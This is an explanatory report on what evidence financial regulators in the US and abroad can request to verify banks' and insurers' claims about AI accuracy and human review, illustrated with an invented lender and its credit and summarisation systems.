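# Evidence of AI accuracy, interpretability and human oversight for financial regulators

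## What an examiner can check, and what a firm merely says

Banks, insurers and investment firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide who gets a loan, catch fraud, answer customers and trade. Financial regulators inspect these firms, which have to account for how often their AI systems are right, whether anyone can explain the outputs, and what part people play in supervising the systems. The inspectors, known in American banking as examiners, work mainly from documents, so their assessment depends heavily on what kind of document a firm can produce.

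If a bank tells its regulator that its credit model is accurate and that a person reviews every decision, an examiner cannot test either claim as stated.

To check a bank's claim that its model is accurate, an examiner needs to know which measure of accuracy the bank uses and what level it treats as good enough. If 4% of borrowers fail to repay, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is right 96% of the time but useless for deciding whom to lend to. The examiner also needs the scores the model gave real applicants when they applied, and their later repayment history. Part of that history will always be missing, because the bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

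To check that every decision was reviewed, an examiner needs the full list of decisions and, for each one, a record of who looked at it, when, with what information, and with what power to change the result. Auditors of American listed companies have long had to make a similar check when judging whether managers' reviews of the accounts are real. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these auditors, warns that confirming a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness." Auditors should look instead at the steps the reviewer took, what the reviewer did about anything odd, and whether the reviewer had the competence and authority to act. They also may not conclude that a review works because no errors have turned up.

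### An invented lender and its two systems

Larkmoor Bank and all the numbers about it are invented. It receives 200,000 loan applications a year and uses two AI systems on them.

Larkmoor built its own credit model. It is a predictive model, which outputs a number that the bank can later compare with what happened. Here the number is the probability that an applicant will default (fail to repay). The model is of a common type called gradient-boosted, made up of several hundred small decision trees. Each tree is a short run of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year, and ends in a small amount to add to or subtract from the estimate. The training software starts from the average default rate among past borrowers, then builds the trees one at a time, each correcting some of the remaining error.

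To score a new applicant, the model adds the trees' positive and negative values to the starting value, then converts the total, F, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−F). With an average default rate of 4%, F starts at about −3.18. If an applicant's trees add 1.2, F ends at −1.98, which is a 12% chance of default. Checking whether 12% is right means waiting to see what share of the applicants who scored near 12% default, because even reading every tree in the model would not show this.

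The other system is a vendor's language model, which produces text one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each based on the preceding text. It condenses the payslips, bank statements and tax returns of Larkmoor's applicants into a page for the underwriter, the employee who decides on the loan. Many different summaries of the same payslip would be acceptable, so there is no single correct summary to check against. The wording may change if the model is run twice on the same documents. The summary may also omit a debt or include an income figure that appears in none of the documents.

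An AI agent is a system that takes several steps and uses tools to reach a goal. Larkmoor would be running one if the bank let this language model request a missing payslip, pull a credit report and enter the result in the loan file. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy agents in 2026 that can work for hours without human intervention.

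The people who build a bank's model are not supposed to be the only ones who check it. Developers choose the data, build the model and test it as they go. Validators, who had no part in building it, test it again and judge whether it suits its intended use. Under *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, validation includes outcomes analysis (whether the predictions came true) and a review of conceptual soundness (whether the design and its assumptions make sense). The guidance excludes generative AI, so it covers Larkmoor's credit model but not the system that writes summaries. Internal auditors check whether the developers and validators did the work the bank's rules require. They normally report to the board, not to the managers whose work they inspect.

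### How an examination runs

The OCC conducts a full, on-site examination of each national bank, generally every 12 to 18 months, according to its *Examinations Overview*. The agency's central handbook on supervision, *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), says the process begins with a request letter. Examiners read the documents the bank sends, divide up the work and meet management to explain what they will review. They then conduct interviews and testing. At an exit meeting, the lead examiner goes through the findings and asks management to commit to fixing any problems. The OCC sends the written findings in a supervisory letter, and the board receives a full report of examination once per supervisory cycle.

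Examiners already have a lot to read. At the Federal Reserve, the collection of examination documents for most banks holds between 100 and more than 1,000 items, some of them over 100 pages long, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. AI now adds to this work. Both the OCC and the Federal Reserve raise it in every routine examination, Tolomia reported, citing a Reuters story based on three people with knowledge of the matter. Examiners ask how staff review outputs, what limits the bank has set on a model's behaviour, and whether someone can switch the system off. So far the agencies have treated these conversations mostly as fact-finding.

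An interview can help an examiner check a firm's claims about human review. Suppose Larkmoor's head of lending tells an examiner that the bank employs six underwriters. At 250 working days a year, 200,000 applications come to 800 a day. Six people working seven hours each, with no breaks, have a little over three minutes per application to read the summary, look at the score and decide. This doesn't prove that the reviews are empty, but it helps the examiner decide which files to pull.

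Examiners can choose which files to pull by judgmental sampling, picking cases that look risky, or by statistical sampling. An OCC booklet covers both. Under the PCAOB's evidence standard, *AS 1105*, auditors may not project results from hand-picked items onto the rest. The standard binds auditors of company accounts, not bank examiners, but the same reasoning applies. Twenty files that Larkmoor itself picked would prove even less than files the examiner picked.

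An examiner can't confirm from a random sample that Larkmoor reviewed every application. Suppose the examiner draws 60 files at random and finds a proper review in all of them. If Larkmoor had skipped a share p of its reviews, the chance of 60 clean files would be (1 − p)^60, which drops to 5% when p is 4.9%. So the examiner can be 95% confident that Larkmoor skipped fewer than about one review in twenty. On 200,000 applications, nearly 10,000 could still have gone unreviewed. To check that none did, the examiner needs a complete log, which software can search for entries with no reviewer. Even with that log, the examiner can't tell whether the reviewers were paying attention.

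Examiners rarely read a model's source code or rerun the model themselves, because examinations are designed to test how the bank manages its risks. An examination starts with a core assessment and can move to expanded procedures, then to verification procedures if doubts remain about the bank's audit, controls or risk management. When examiners find a deficiency, the OCC expects the bank to work out how far it extends, and reserves further investigation by its own staff for cases such as failing banks and suspected fraud. Examiners would also learn little from the code that trains a gradient-boosted model, because it is largely generic and the model's behaviour comes from the training data. To rerun the model, they would need that data, the exact model version and the software around it. For the bought-in language model, Larkmoor may hold neither the code nor the model.

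The findings that examiners issue have also changed. The OCC's main formal finding is the "matter requiring attention", which obliges a bank to act. *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), an OCC policy dated 27 August, allows examiners to issue one only for an imprudent practice that has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm, or for a substantive violation of banking law. Examiners must prioritise these risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation. Lesser weaknesses can become "supervisory observations", which the bank does not have to act on. A gap in Larkmoor's review log would probably be recorded as an observation, unless it came with losses or a substantive violation of law.

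Binding findings on AI were already uncommon. In its May 2025 report, the GAO counted 17 from the OCC since fiscal year 2020. An OCC review of AI at seven large banks from 2019 to 2023 produced none, although some of the banks had rated their AI models low risk, which can mean less frequent checks.

The August policy also gives internal auditors more weight. When examiners confirm that a bank has fixed a problem, they must "substantially rely" on internal audit's work, provided that audit has checked the fix and the OCC rates the audit function as satisfactory. In March, Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, had reported that risk managers feared auditors were replacing supervisors, which could weaken independence. The worry is fair, because if the examiner relies on the auditor and the auditor relies on the validator, the examiner's conclusion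 depends heavily on what the validator wrote down.

### Policy, assertion, record and reproduction

A request letter can produce four kinds of answer, which look much alike on paper. A policy sets out what should happen. An assertion is the firm's statement that it did happen. A record is made at the time it happens, and a reproduction is the same result obtained again by the examiner or a third party. The examples below show how each would look for Larkmoor's sentence.

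| | "Our credit model is accurate" | "Every decision is reviewed by a person" |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A manual that calls for an accuracy test each year | A manual that tells underwriters to read each file before deciding |
| Assertion | "The model passed its last test" | "Our underwriters read every file" |
| Record | The stored score for each application, with its date and model version | An automatic log of who opened which file, for how long, and what they changed |
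| Reproduction | An outsider recomputes the error rate from stored scores and repayments | A second underwriter decides a sample of the same files afresh and reaches the same results |

Firms often send a policy when the examiner wanted records. A manual is good evidence that somebody thought about the problem, and its absence is a bad sign, but it doesn't show that an underwriter opened a particular file. The OCC (2026), which now uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, lists "Assurance" as a separate heading in its November 2026 framework for examiners. The term means evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively", which a policy cannot provide.

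Assertions are harder to spot, because they can take the form of records. If Larkmoor's head of lending writes a memo in the week before the examination to confirm that all reviews took place last year, the memo is still an assertion, even though it has a date, a signature and a file number. Under PCAOB rules, auditors may not conclude that a control works from staff's answers alone, and putting those answers in a memo doesn't make them stronger evidence. Assertions can also be false. The Securities and Exchange Commission examined about 30 investment advisers on AI in 2023, and its officials told the GAO that several had misrepresented their use of it.

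An examiner can reproduce a firm's result in a weaker or a stronger way. The PCAOB separates recalculation, which checks the arithmetic, from reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure that the company's staff originally carried out. An examiner who takes Larkmoor's spreadsheet of scores and repayments and gets the same error rate has recalculated. If the bank had left the worst loans out of the spreadsheet, the examiner would get the same wrong answer. Drawing the loans afresh from the bank's main ledger before computing the rate takes longer but is a much better test.

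### Five tests of a record

An examiner will rely mostly on records, which vary a good deal in quality. For example, Larkmoor might support the first half of its sentence with a validation report from May that gives the credit model's error rate on last year's loans.

An examiner can check whether the report is relevant to the claim. Larkmoor's claim covers all its lending, but if the validators tested only personal loans, their report is not evidence about car loans. Relevance also depends on detail, because a good average can hide a product or a group of customers for which the model does badly. In audit, the PCAOB ties relevance to how directly a procedure tests the claim, when the auditor carries it out and how finely the information is broken down.

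The report must also cover the system the bank currently uses. If the validators tested version 3.1 and the bank switched to version 3.2 in July, even an honest and careful report describes a model that no longer scores anyone. This can happen by accident, and it is easy to miss when the documents refer only to "the credit model".

A record's value as evidence also depends on when it was made. The stored scores date from the day of each application, before anyone knew who would repay. A list of scores that the bank reconstructs a year later is weaker evidence, because whoever compiles it knows who repaid and may know that an examination is coming. Late records still have some value, but the later they are made, the closer they come to assertions.

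Independence is a matter of degree. Auditors treat evidence from a knowledgeable outside source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence they obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they get through others. Larkmoor's validators have some independence because they did not build the model, but they have less if they report to the executive whose bonus depends on launching it. The vendor's test results for the language model come from outside the bank, but they are hardly independent because the vendor wants to make the sale.

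Last, an examiner can check whether someone else can get the same result. This should be simple for the credit model if Larkmoor kept the test data and the exact model version, because the same inputs give the same score. The language model may produce two different summaries from the same set of payslips, both of them good. An outsider can instead try to reproduce the error rate over several hundred summaries, which should be about the same each time.

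The five tests do not carry equal weight. A report on the wrong product or version is no evidence for the claim, however independent its writer. A report that is late, or that came from the developers, is weaker evidence, and other records can make up some of the difference, but more of the same kind cannot. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors already cannot compensate for the poor quality of one type of evidence by collecting more of it. If an examiner can learn almost nothing about whether a review works from a single bare sign-off, the examiner will not learn much more from 200,000 of them.

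## What financial regulators ask to see

Federal law lets OCC examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs, so they can ask for almost any record the bank holds. Larkmoor must hand over any validation report it has on its credit model if an examiner asks for it. Whether Larkmoor had to write that report depends on what regulators tell banks to document, and most of what American regulators have published on AI does not bind the firms they inspect.

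A regulator cannot obtain a record that nobody made, however broad its powers. If Larkmoor did not store its scores in March, an examiner who arrives in December can only ask the bank to reconstruct them.

### Federal guidance on bank models

For 15 years American banks managed their models under SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, issued as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance also supersedes a 2021 statement on the models that banks use to comply with money-laundering law. The OCC also rescinded the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit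 scoring models, the kind of model Larkmoor runs.

The agencies describe good practice in developing and testing a model, validating and monitoring it, governing it, and dealing with models from vendors. They don't prescribe a set of documents, so an examiner has to work out which records good practice would produce. Testing during development should produce results, validation should produce a report, and monitoring should produce a series of figures over time. If Larkmoor says it monitors its credit model every month but can show figures for only two months of the year, the gap suggests that it may not be monitoring as often as it says, even though no rule required it to keep all twelve months of figures.

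The guidance defines a model narrowly, as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Simple spreadsheet arithmetic and a fixed rule that rejects every applicant under 18 do not qualify. The agencies also excluded generative AI and AI agents, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving". However, an underwriter with three minutes per file may rely on an AI summary as heavily as on the credit score.

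The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also apply to a smaller bank if its models are widespread and complex, or if it does business outside traditional community banking. If Larkmoor had $20 billion in assets, an examiner could argue that it has significant exposure to model risk because it scores 200,000 applicants a year with a model made up of several hundred decision trees. Larkmoor could reply that it has only one such model. The agencies gave no figure that would settle the argument. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that its guidance does not require community banks to validate their models every year.

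The OCC then wrote, unusually for a regulator, that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". If Larkmoor had never validated its credit model, an examiner could not fault the bank merely for departing from the guidance. To issue a binding finding, the examiner would need grounds that meet the OCC's August policy on matters requiring attention. A missing validation report could support such a finding, but the examiner would usually also have to show what harm the unvalidated model had done or could do.

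### The OCC's framework for its own examiners

In April the agencies said they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its examiners to assess how banks use AI in ordinary business, from credit decisions and payments to customer service. The OCC took "super intelligence", its new name for AI, from an executive order issued in the autumn. In a footnote, the OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content, which is much the same assertion its examiners will hear from banks.

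The framework mainly concerns generative AI and agents, since the April guidance deals with other models. It has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars:

- **Purpose:** defined purpose and permitted use.
- **Risk:** risk classification and criticality assessment.
- **Control:** human oversight controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance and cybersecurity.
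- **Oversight:** governance and accountability, performance monitoring, and reporting and transparency, with the human oversight controls again.
- **Resilience:** operational resilience, with cybersecurity again.
- **Assurance:** testing, documentation and auditability, third-party and vendor risk, and internal audit and independent challenge.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers several components of the framework that describe records an examiner could request. Before a system goes live, and after any material change, a bank may write down what the system is and is not for, who may start it, which data it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. For Larkmoor's language model, this could be a single page stating that the system summarises income documents,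 does not recommend a decision and cannot change the loan file. An examiner could then compare the page with the system's actual permissions, which is a much better test than reading the page alone.

The bank's inventory of AI systems may link these limits to each system's responsible owner, origin and monitoring arrangements. Each use may have its own risk assessment, which considers factors such as whether a wrong decision can be reversed. Internal reports may cover incidents, exceptions to controls and customers the bank had to compensate. Data governance may extend to what the system creates, including prompts, outputs and logs. Prompts, outputs and logs are the most useful to an examiner because software can store them as the system runs, before anybody knows which ones will matter.

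The OCC lets the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing vary with how material the use is. It also accepts that model risk practices may need to be adapted for systems that vendors update continuously or that give different outputs for the same input. For example, if the vendor changed Larkmoor's language model every month, validating it once a year would make little sense.

The OCC judges a system's risk by what could go wrong. In its example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. A bank therefore cannot excuse thin records by saying its software is simple.

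All of this is worded with "may" and "could". *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI or risk management, and does not intend it to create new expectations or enforceable standards. Examiners also should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks will probably still read the framework closely. Morrison Foerster advises its clients that it gives them insight into what examiners may consider, which is good reason for a bank to prepare answers. But a bank breaks no rule by ignoring the framework, and an examiner who finds no purpose statement for a language model cannot cite Bulletin 2026-54 as requiring one.

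### State bank supervisors

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). These banks also have a federal supervisor, usually the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state agencies' umbrella group, released its own AI framework. The group's announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, describes the framework as a resource for state examiners who assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, including many mortgage lenders and money transmitters.

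Pape describes the contents as the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The state framework covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026), so it includes systems that the federal agencies left out in April. By mid-November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) was reporting that states were making AI part of routine supervision and setting expectations for how firms document its use.

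A small state-chartered bank is likely to notice the difference. The April guidance hardly applies to such a bank, since its assets may be far below $30 billion and its only AI system may be a chatbot. The first examiner to bring a written list of AI documents may well come from the state. If a federal examiner then asks about the same chatbot, the bank could find that the federal guidance excludes a system the state's list covers. The state framework is only a tool for examiners, however, and a state's power to demand records comes from its banking laws.

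### The insurance commissioners' exhibits

States are the main regulators of American insurers, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation*, a working draft, contains four exhibits, which are forms with questions about AI. A state regulator can send an insurer all or part of them to supplement existing examination procedures.

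In Exhibit A, the insurer reports its use of AI in 14 areas of its business, including marketing, underwriting, claims, fraud, reserves and reinsurance. For each area, it describes what its AI models do and gives the number in use, the number that affect consumers, the number with a material financial impact and the number introduced in the past 12 months. A regulator may decide from these answers that the insurer uses so little AI, or such low-risk AI, that no further questions are needed.

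Exhibit B covers governance and comes in two versions. In the narrative version, regulators request:

- the insurer's governance framework, with the role that maintains it, how often the board receives reports, and how the insurer judges whether the framework works;
- an account of AI systems that generate financial transactions, affect consumers, feed the financial statements or influence risk assessments;
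- the policy on vendors, model design and testing, and a description of how the insurer tests the systems it built and those it bought;
- the policy on AI that outside professionals use on the insurer's behalf, such as actuaries, claims handlers and auditors;
- the unit responsible for assessing AI risk, and its methods.

In the checklist version, the insurer states whether it has a written AI programme, when it adopted the programme and what part the board or management played. It then gives the page where its procedures cover each of 14 subjects, including unfair trade practices, data privacy, staff training, suitability for intended use, vendor procurement and consumer complaints.

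Exhibit C covers individual high-risk models. The insurer gives the model's name, type, launch date, developer or vendor, risk rating, known risks and limitations, purpose, and whether it automates, augments or supports decisions. The insurer also describes how it tests the outputs for problems such as drift (a change in the data or in how inputs relate to outcomes), inaccuracy and bias, and gives the date of the last test. Finally, it explains how the model affects the financial statements, how staff review the model for legal compliance, and whether any regulator has acted against the company over it.

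Exhibit D lists more than 20 types of data, including income, driving behaviour, medical information, aerial imagery, social media and voice analysis. For each type it uses in its models, the insurer states the kind of model, the purpose, and whether the data came from inside the company or from a vendor. It must name any vendor.

Many of the answers on these forms will be policies and assertions. An insurer could fill in every field of the draft Exhibit C, including the date of the last test, without attaching a test report. The form is still useful because the examiner can see from it which reports should exist. Checking a test date against the report is also easier than verifying a paragraph about the insurer's commitment to accuracy.

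The bigger weakness in the draft is that the insurer decides which of its models are high-risk. A claims model that the company rates as moderate could be left out of Exhibit C. Regulators can check for this by requesting the company's risk assessment and a model inventory, and an examiner would be wise to do so before accepting a short list of high-risk models.

*NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reported that insurance trade groups had heavily criticised the forms project and that ten companies were due to take part in a pilot. At a February meeting, Commissioner Houdek explained that regulators wanted a broad pilot so they could collect as much information as possible and then narrow the scope (NAIC, 2026). Participants also discussed wording to make clear that the governance questions create no new requirements.

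The pilot began in March with 12 states and was due to run through September, according to the NAIC. In June, the NAIC (2026) reported that states had used the exhibits in examinations of how insurers treat customers, in financial examinations and analyses, and in more general inquiries. By August, the tool had been renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026). In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the association was broadening the pilot.

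The autumn revisions dealt with some of the draft's weaknesses. NAIC staff describe them in a summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*:

- **Exhibit A** now contains an explicit request for a model inventory, which the earlier version had only implied. Insurers give more detail on model types, separately for models with a direct consumer impact and those with a material financial impact. Either the regulator sets the threshold for what counts as material, or the insurer discloses its own.
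- **Exhibit B** has a new question on explainability and transparency. Insurers using the checklist give the document's name as well as the page, and answer new questions on materiality and the oversight of third-party models.
- **Exhibit C** now separates a model's risks from its limitations and seeks more on how the insurer developed it.
- **Exhibit D** links each set of data to the models that rely on it. Regulators may also request a data dictionary, which explains what each field means.

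Staff also added a definition of agentic AI and guidance on machine learning. The guidance uses the example of generalised linear models, a statistical method that insurers have long used to set prices. If Exhibit A shows that an insurer uses only such models, regulators can stop there. This answers part of the complaint about burden while keeping older models in the count.

The working group planned two comment periods in the autumn and aimed to adopt the final version at the Fall National Meeting in November, according to the NAIC (2026). Adoption does not make the exhibits law. State regulators can choose whether to use them, and under the draft, they should be ready to cite their examination powers or some other authority when they do. An insurer that receives Exhibit C during an examination may therefore have to answer it, although no rule required the company to keep its records in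 that form.

### Rules outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires firms to make the records. Its high-risk category covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, unless the purpose is to detect fraud, and AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

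If Larkmoor lent in the EU with a credit model it had built itself, the bank would be the model's "provider" under the Act, the party with most of the duties. Before using the model, Larkmoor would have to draw up technical documentation covering the system's purpose and design, training data, expected accuracy, human oversight measures and testing procedures. The documentation must include test logs, along with test reports dated and signed by the person responsible. The model must also record events automatically while it runs. Larkmoor would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and assess in writing how the model could affect people's fundamental rights.

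The language model that writes summaries is harder to classify. The Act exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task for an assessment, but not if they profile individuals. A system that summarizes a person's income and debts for a lending decision could well be profiling that person, in which case the exemption would not apply.

Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. The minimum for logs is only six months, which is short for a credit model because many defaults happen later than that. Financial firms must keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires, so they may hold them for longer. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But in credit and insurance the provider generally checks its own compliance before launch, so examiners have to find out for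 themselves whether the documentation is accurate.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, set out its expectations in a supervisory statement, SS1/23. Since May 2024, the statement has applied to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The PRA expects these banks to keep a full model inventory and to document development thoroughly enough for an independent expert to understand the model and replicate its results. The PRA's definition of a model also allows for qualitative outputs, so it can include some language models that the American definition would exclude. A supervisory statement is not a rule, but the PRA can use its wider powers to act on serious shortcomings.

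Canada's banking and insurance supervisor published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. It covers models, explicitly including AI, at all federally regulated financial institutions, and expects each institution to keep an inventory with details such as a model's owner, developer, origin and risk rating. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. They call for an AI inventory, an assessment of how material each use is, and controls throughout a system's life. Breaching a Singaporean guideline is not an offence, but the authority can take it into account when it rates a firm's risk.

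The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the major economies, set out sound practices for AI in June 2026. The board has no power over firms, so its advice applies to them only if national authorities adopt it.

| Authority and text | Systems covered | Records named | Binding on firms? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal bank agencies, SR 26-2 and Bulletin 2026-13 | Quantitative models, mainly at banks above $30 billion; no generative AI or agents | No fixed list; guidance on testing, validation, monitoring and governance | No | April 2026 |
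| OCC, Bulletin 2026-54 | Mainly generative AI and agents | Purpose statement, inventory, risk assessment, tests, internal reports | No | November 2026 |
| US state bank supervisors, AI framework | AI at state banks and licensed nonbanks | Documents and questions for examiners to choose from | No | September 2026 |
| US insurance commissioners, Exhibits A to D | Insurers' AI | Model counts and inventory, governance programme, test details, data sources | No, but examination law may compel answers | Pilot from March 2026 |
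| EU, AI Act | Credit scoring; life and health insurance | Technical documentation, test reports, event logs, oversight measures | Yes | Applies from December 2027 |
| UK PRA, SS1/23 | Models at banks with approved capital models | Inventory, development documentation, validation | Supervisory expectation | May 2024 |
| Canada, E-23 | Models, including AI, at federally regulated institutions | Inventory with owner, origin and risk rating | Supervisory guideline | May 2027 |
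| Singapore, AI risk guidelines | AI at all financial institutions | Inventory, assessment of materiality, life-cycle controls | Guideline, not law | Proposed November 2025 |

### Principles or a list of documents

Regulators, bankers and politicians disagree about whether firms should have to keep a fixed set of documents or only follow broad principles.

The first argument for principles is that the technology changes quickly. The authorities wrote SR 11-7 for statistical models, and banks later had to work out how it applied to language models. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion piece critical of the April guidance, concedes that rigid use of SR 11-7 created uncertainty and was slowing careful deployment. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation.

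The OCC pointed out in April that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another with a different risk profile. A lender with one credit model would gain little from a file designed for a trading bank with hundreds of models. Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. On this view, a long compulsory list wastes effort on systems that can do little damage.

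Firms can also treat required documents as an end in themselves, and produce every one without having a control that works. The American Banker piece notes that Enron had a risk committee, Arthur Andersen had quality controls and WorldCom had internal audit. It uses these examples to criticise the AI committees and tool policies that many firms now have, but they are equally a problem for anyone who wants a longer list of required documents.

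Supporters of prescription reply that principles leave a gap. The same piece accuses the agencies of removing a framework without replacing it, which it distinguishes from removing one that does not fit. It cites a Deloitte report in which close to three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. Those figures are for companies in general, so banks may be better prepared, but probably not all of them are ready.

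Prescriptive guidance might also suit banks. Examiners will still want to know how a bank tests and monitors its language models, and without a list of requirements the bank has to guess what will satisfy them. The American Banker piece adds that the GAO found SR 11-7 to be a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress review and overturn agency rules, although the agencies had issued it as guidance. The piece infers that SR 26-2 may carry similar weight in practice. That is probably an overstatement, because banks that trust the agencies' assurances have less to fear than they did in 2011. The agencies have now said in writing that they will not criticize banks for departing from the guidance, and the OCC has made formal findings harder to issue.

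Some politicians object to this. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance and that state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap the policies that raised the threshold for supervisory criticism, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

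Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a position between the two camps. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners can use some existing tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. He has a point about their powers, since an examiner does not need a new rule to ask Larkmoor how it checks the summaries or to pull 60 files. But these tools work much less well when the bank has not kept the evidence.

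The two sides are partly arguing about different records. Larkmoor can write a missing policy next week, and it can run a late validation if it still has the data and the model version. But it cannot recover a summary that an underwriter read in March and nobody saved, or find out who opened a file if the system kept no log. Regulators could require a short list of records that cannot be recreated later. This would avoid most of the objections to prescription, because it would not tie banks to any particular technology or way of measuring accuracy. However, banks would have to protect the sensitive personal data in stored summaries. Regulators could leave the choice of tests and measures to principles, since the differences among banks are a much stronger argument against prescription there.

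## Tying each record to a system, a version and a decision

A test result describes one configuration of a system, and a bank can change the configuration without changing the model. Suppose Larkmoor's validators find that 3% of the borrowers its credit software recommended for approval later defaulted. At the time, the software recommended refusing anyone with a predicted default risk above 10%. The bank later raises this cutoff to 15% to win more business. Using the same model, the software now recommends approving an applicant with a 12% risk, whom it would previously have recommended refusing. The 3% figure no longer describes Larkmoor's lending, because the bank's borrowers now include riskier people.

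If the validation report names the model but omits the cutoff, an examiner can't tell which lending policy the 3% belongs to.

An examiner can connect a test to a loan by using several records. The bank's inventory lists its AI systems. A version record identifies exactly what was running, data lineage shows where the data came from, and a change record shows how one version replaced another. The system automatically writes an event log, which links a version to an individual decision.

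In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) considers the common claim that the deployed agent is the one the firm documented. An auditor can settle this by comparing the identifiers in the log of a run with the approved versions of the model, its tools and controls such as approval steps. Zhao points out that draft documentation templates from NIST, the US standards agency, cover only datasets and models. A bank could complete them and still have no set place to record an approval step.

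### The inventory entry

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) lists what firms can record about each use of AI in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report that has since appeared in final form, according to the Bank of Japan. A good entry for Larkmoor's credit model, which adds a few details to the board's list, would contain:

- a permanent identifier, and the name staff use for the system;
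- the approved use (recommending decisions on personal and car loans) and any prohibited uses;
- the owner, the developer, and whether the bank built or bought the system;
- the version in service, and the dates on which each earlier version started and stopped;
- the data sources, and any other systems it depends on;
- the materiality and risk ratings, the known limitations, and the date and file reference of the last validation.

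The start and stop dates are easy to leave out, but an examiner needs them to match a loan to a version.

For agents, the FSB found that some banks also list the tools each agent can use, its components and its guardrails. Some large banks keep their inventories in dedicated software, while others that use less AI keep theirs in spreadsheets. A spreadsheet is fine for Larkmoor's two systems if the bank keeps old copies, because overwriting a cell erases part of the history.

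An examiner can look for systems missing from the inventory by comparing it with the bank's payments to vendors. If Larkmoor pays a monthly bill to a model provider that appears nowhere in the inventory, somebody is probably using a system the bank hasn't listed.

### Versions, data lineage and changes

Two different files can both be named "credit model 3.1", so a version number alone doesn't identify a file. A hash function deals with this by turning a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is always the same for the same file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a string of 64 characters, and changing one digit in one of the model's trees gives a completely different string. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hash in the version record matches that of the archived file, the examiner has the right file.

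For version 3.1, the record should hold:

- the hash of the model file;
- the identifier and hash of the training data snapshot, a frozen copy of the data;
- the code commit, which identifies the exact state of the code that prepared the data and trained the model;
- the versions of the software libraries the code relies on;
- the decision threshold, here 10%, and any fixed rules that can overrule the score;
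- the approver, and the times the version entered and left service.

Larkmoor can't hash the vendor's language model, because it doesn't have the file. It can record the provider's exact model version, not just the product name, but it has to trust the provider not to change the model behind that label. The bank also needs to record the full prompt (the standing instructions it sends with each request), the version of any document collection the model searches, and the sampling settings. The most important setting is usually the temperature, which controls how often the model picks something other than the most likely next word; at zero, it always picks the most likely one.

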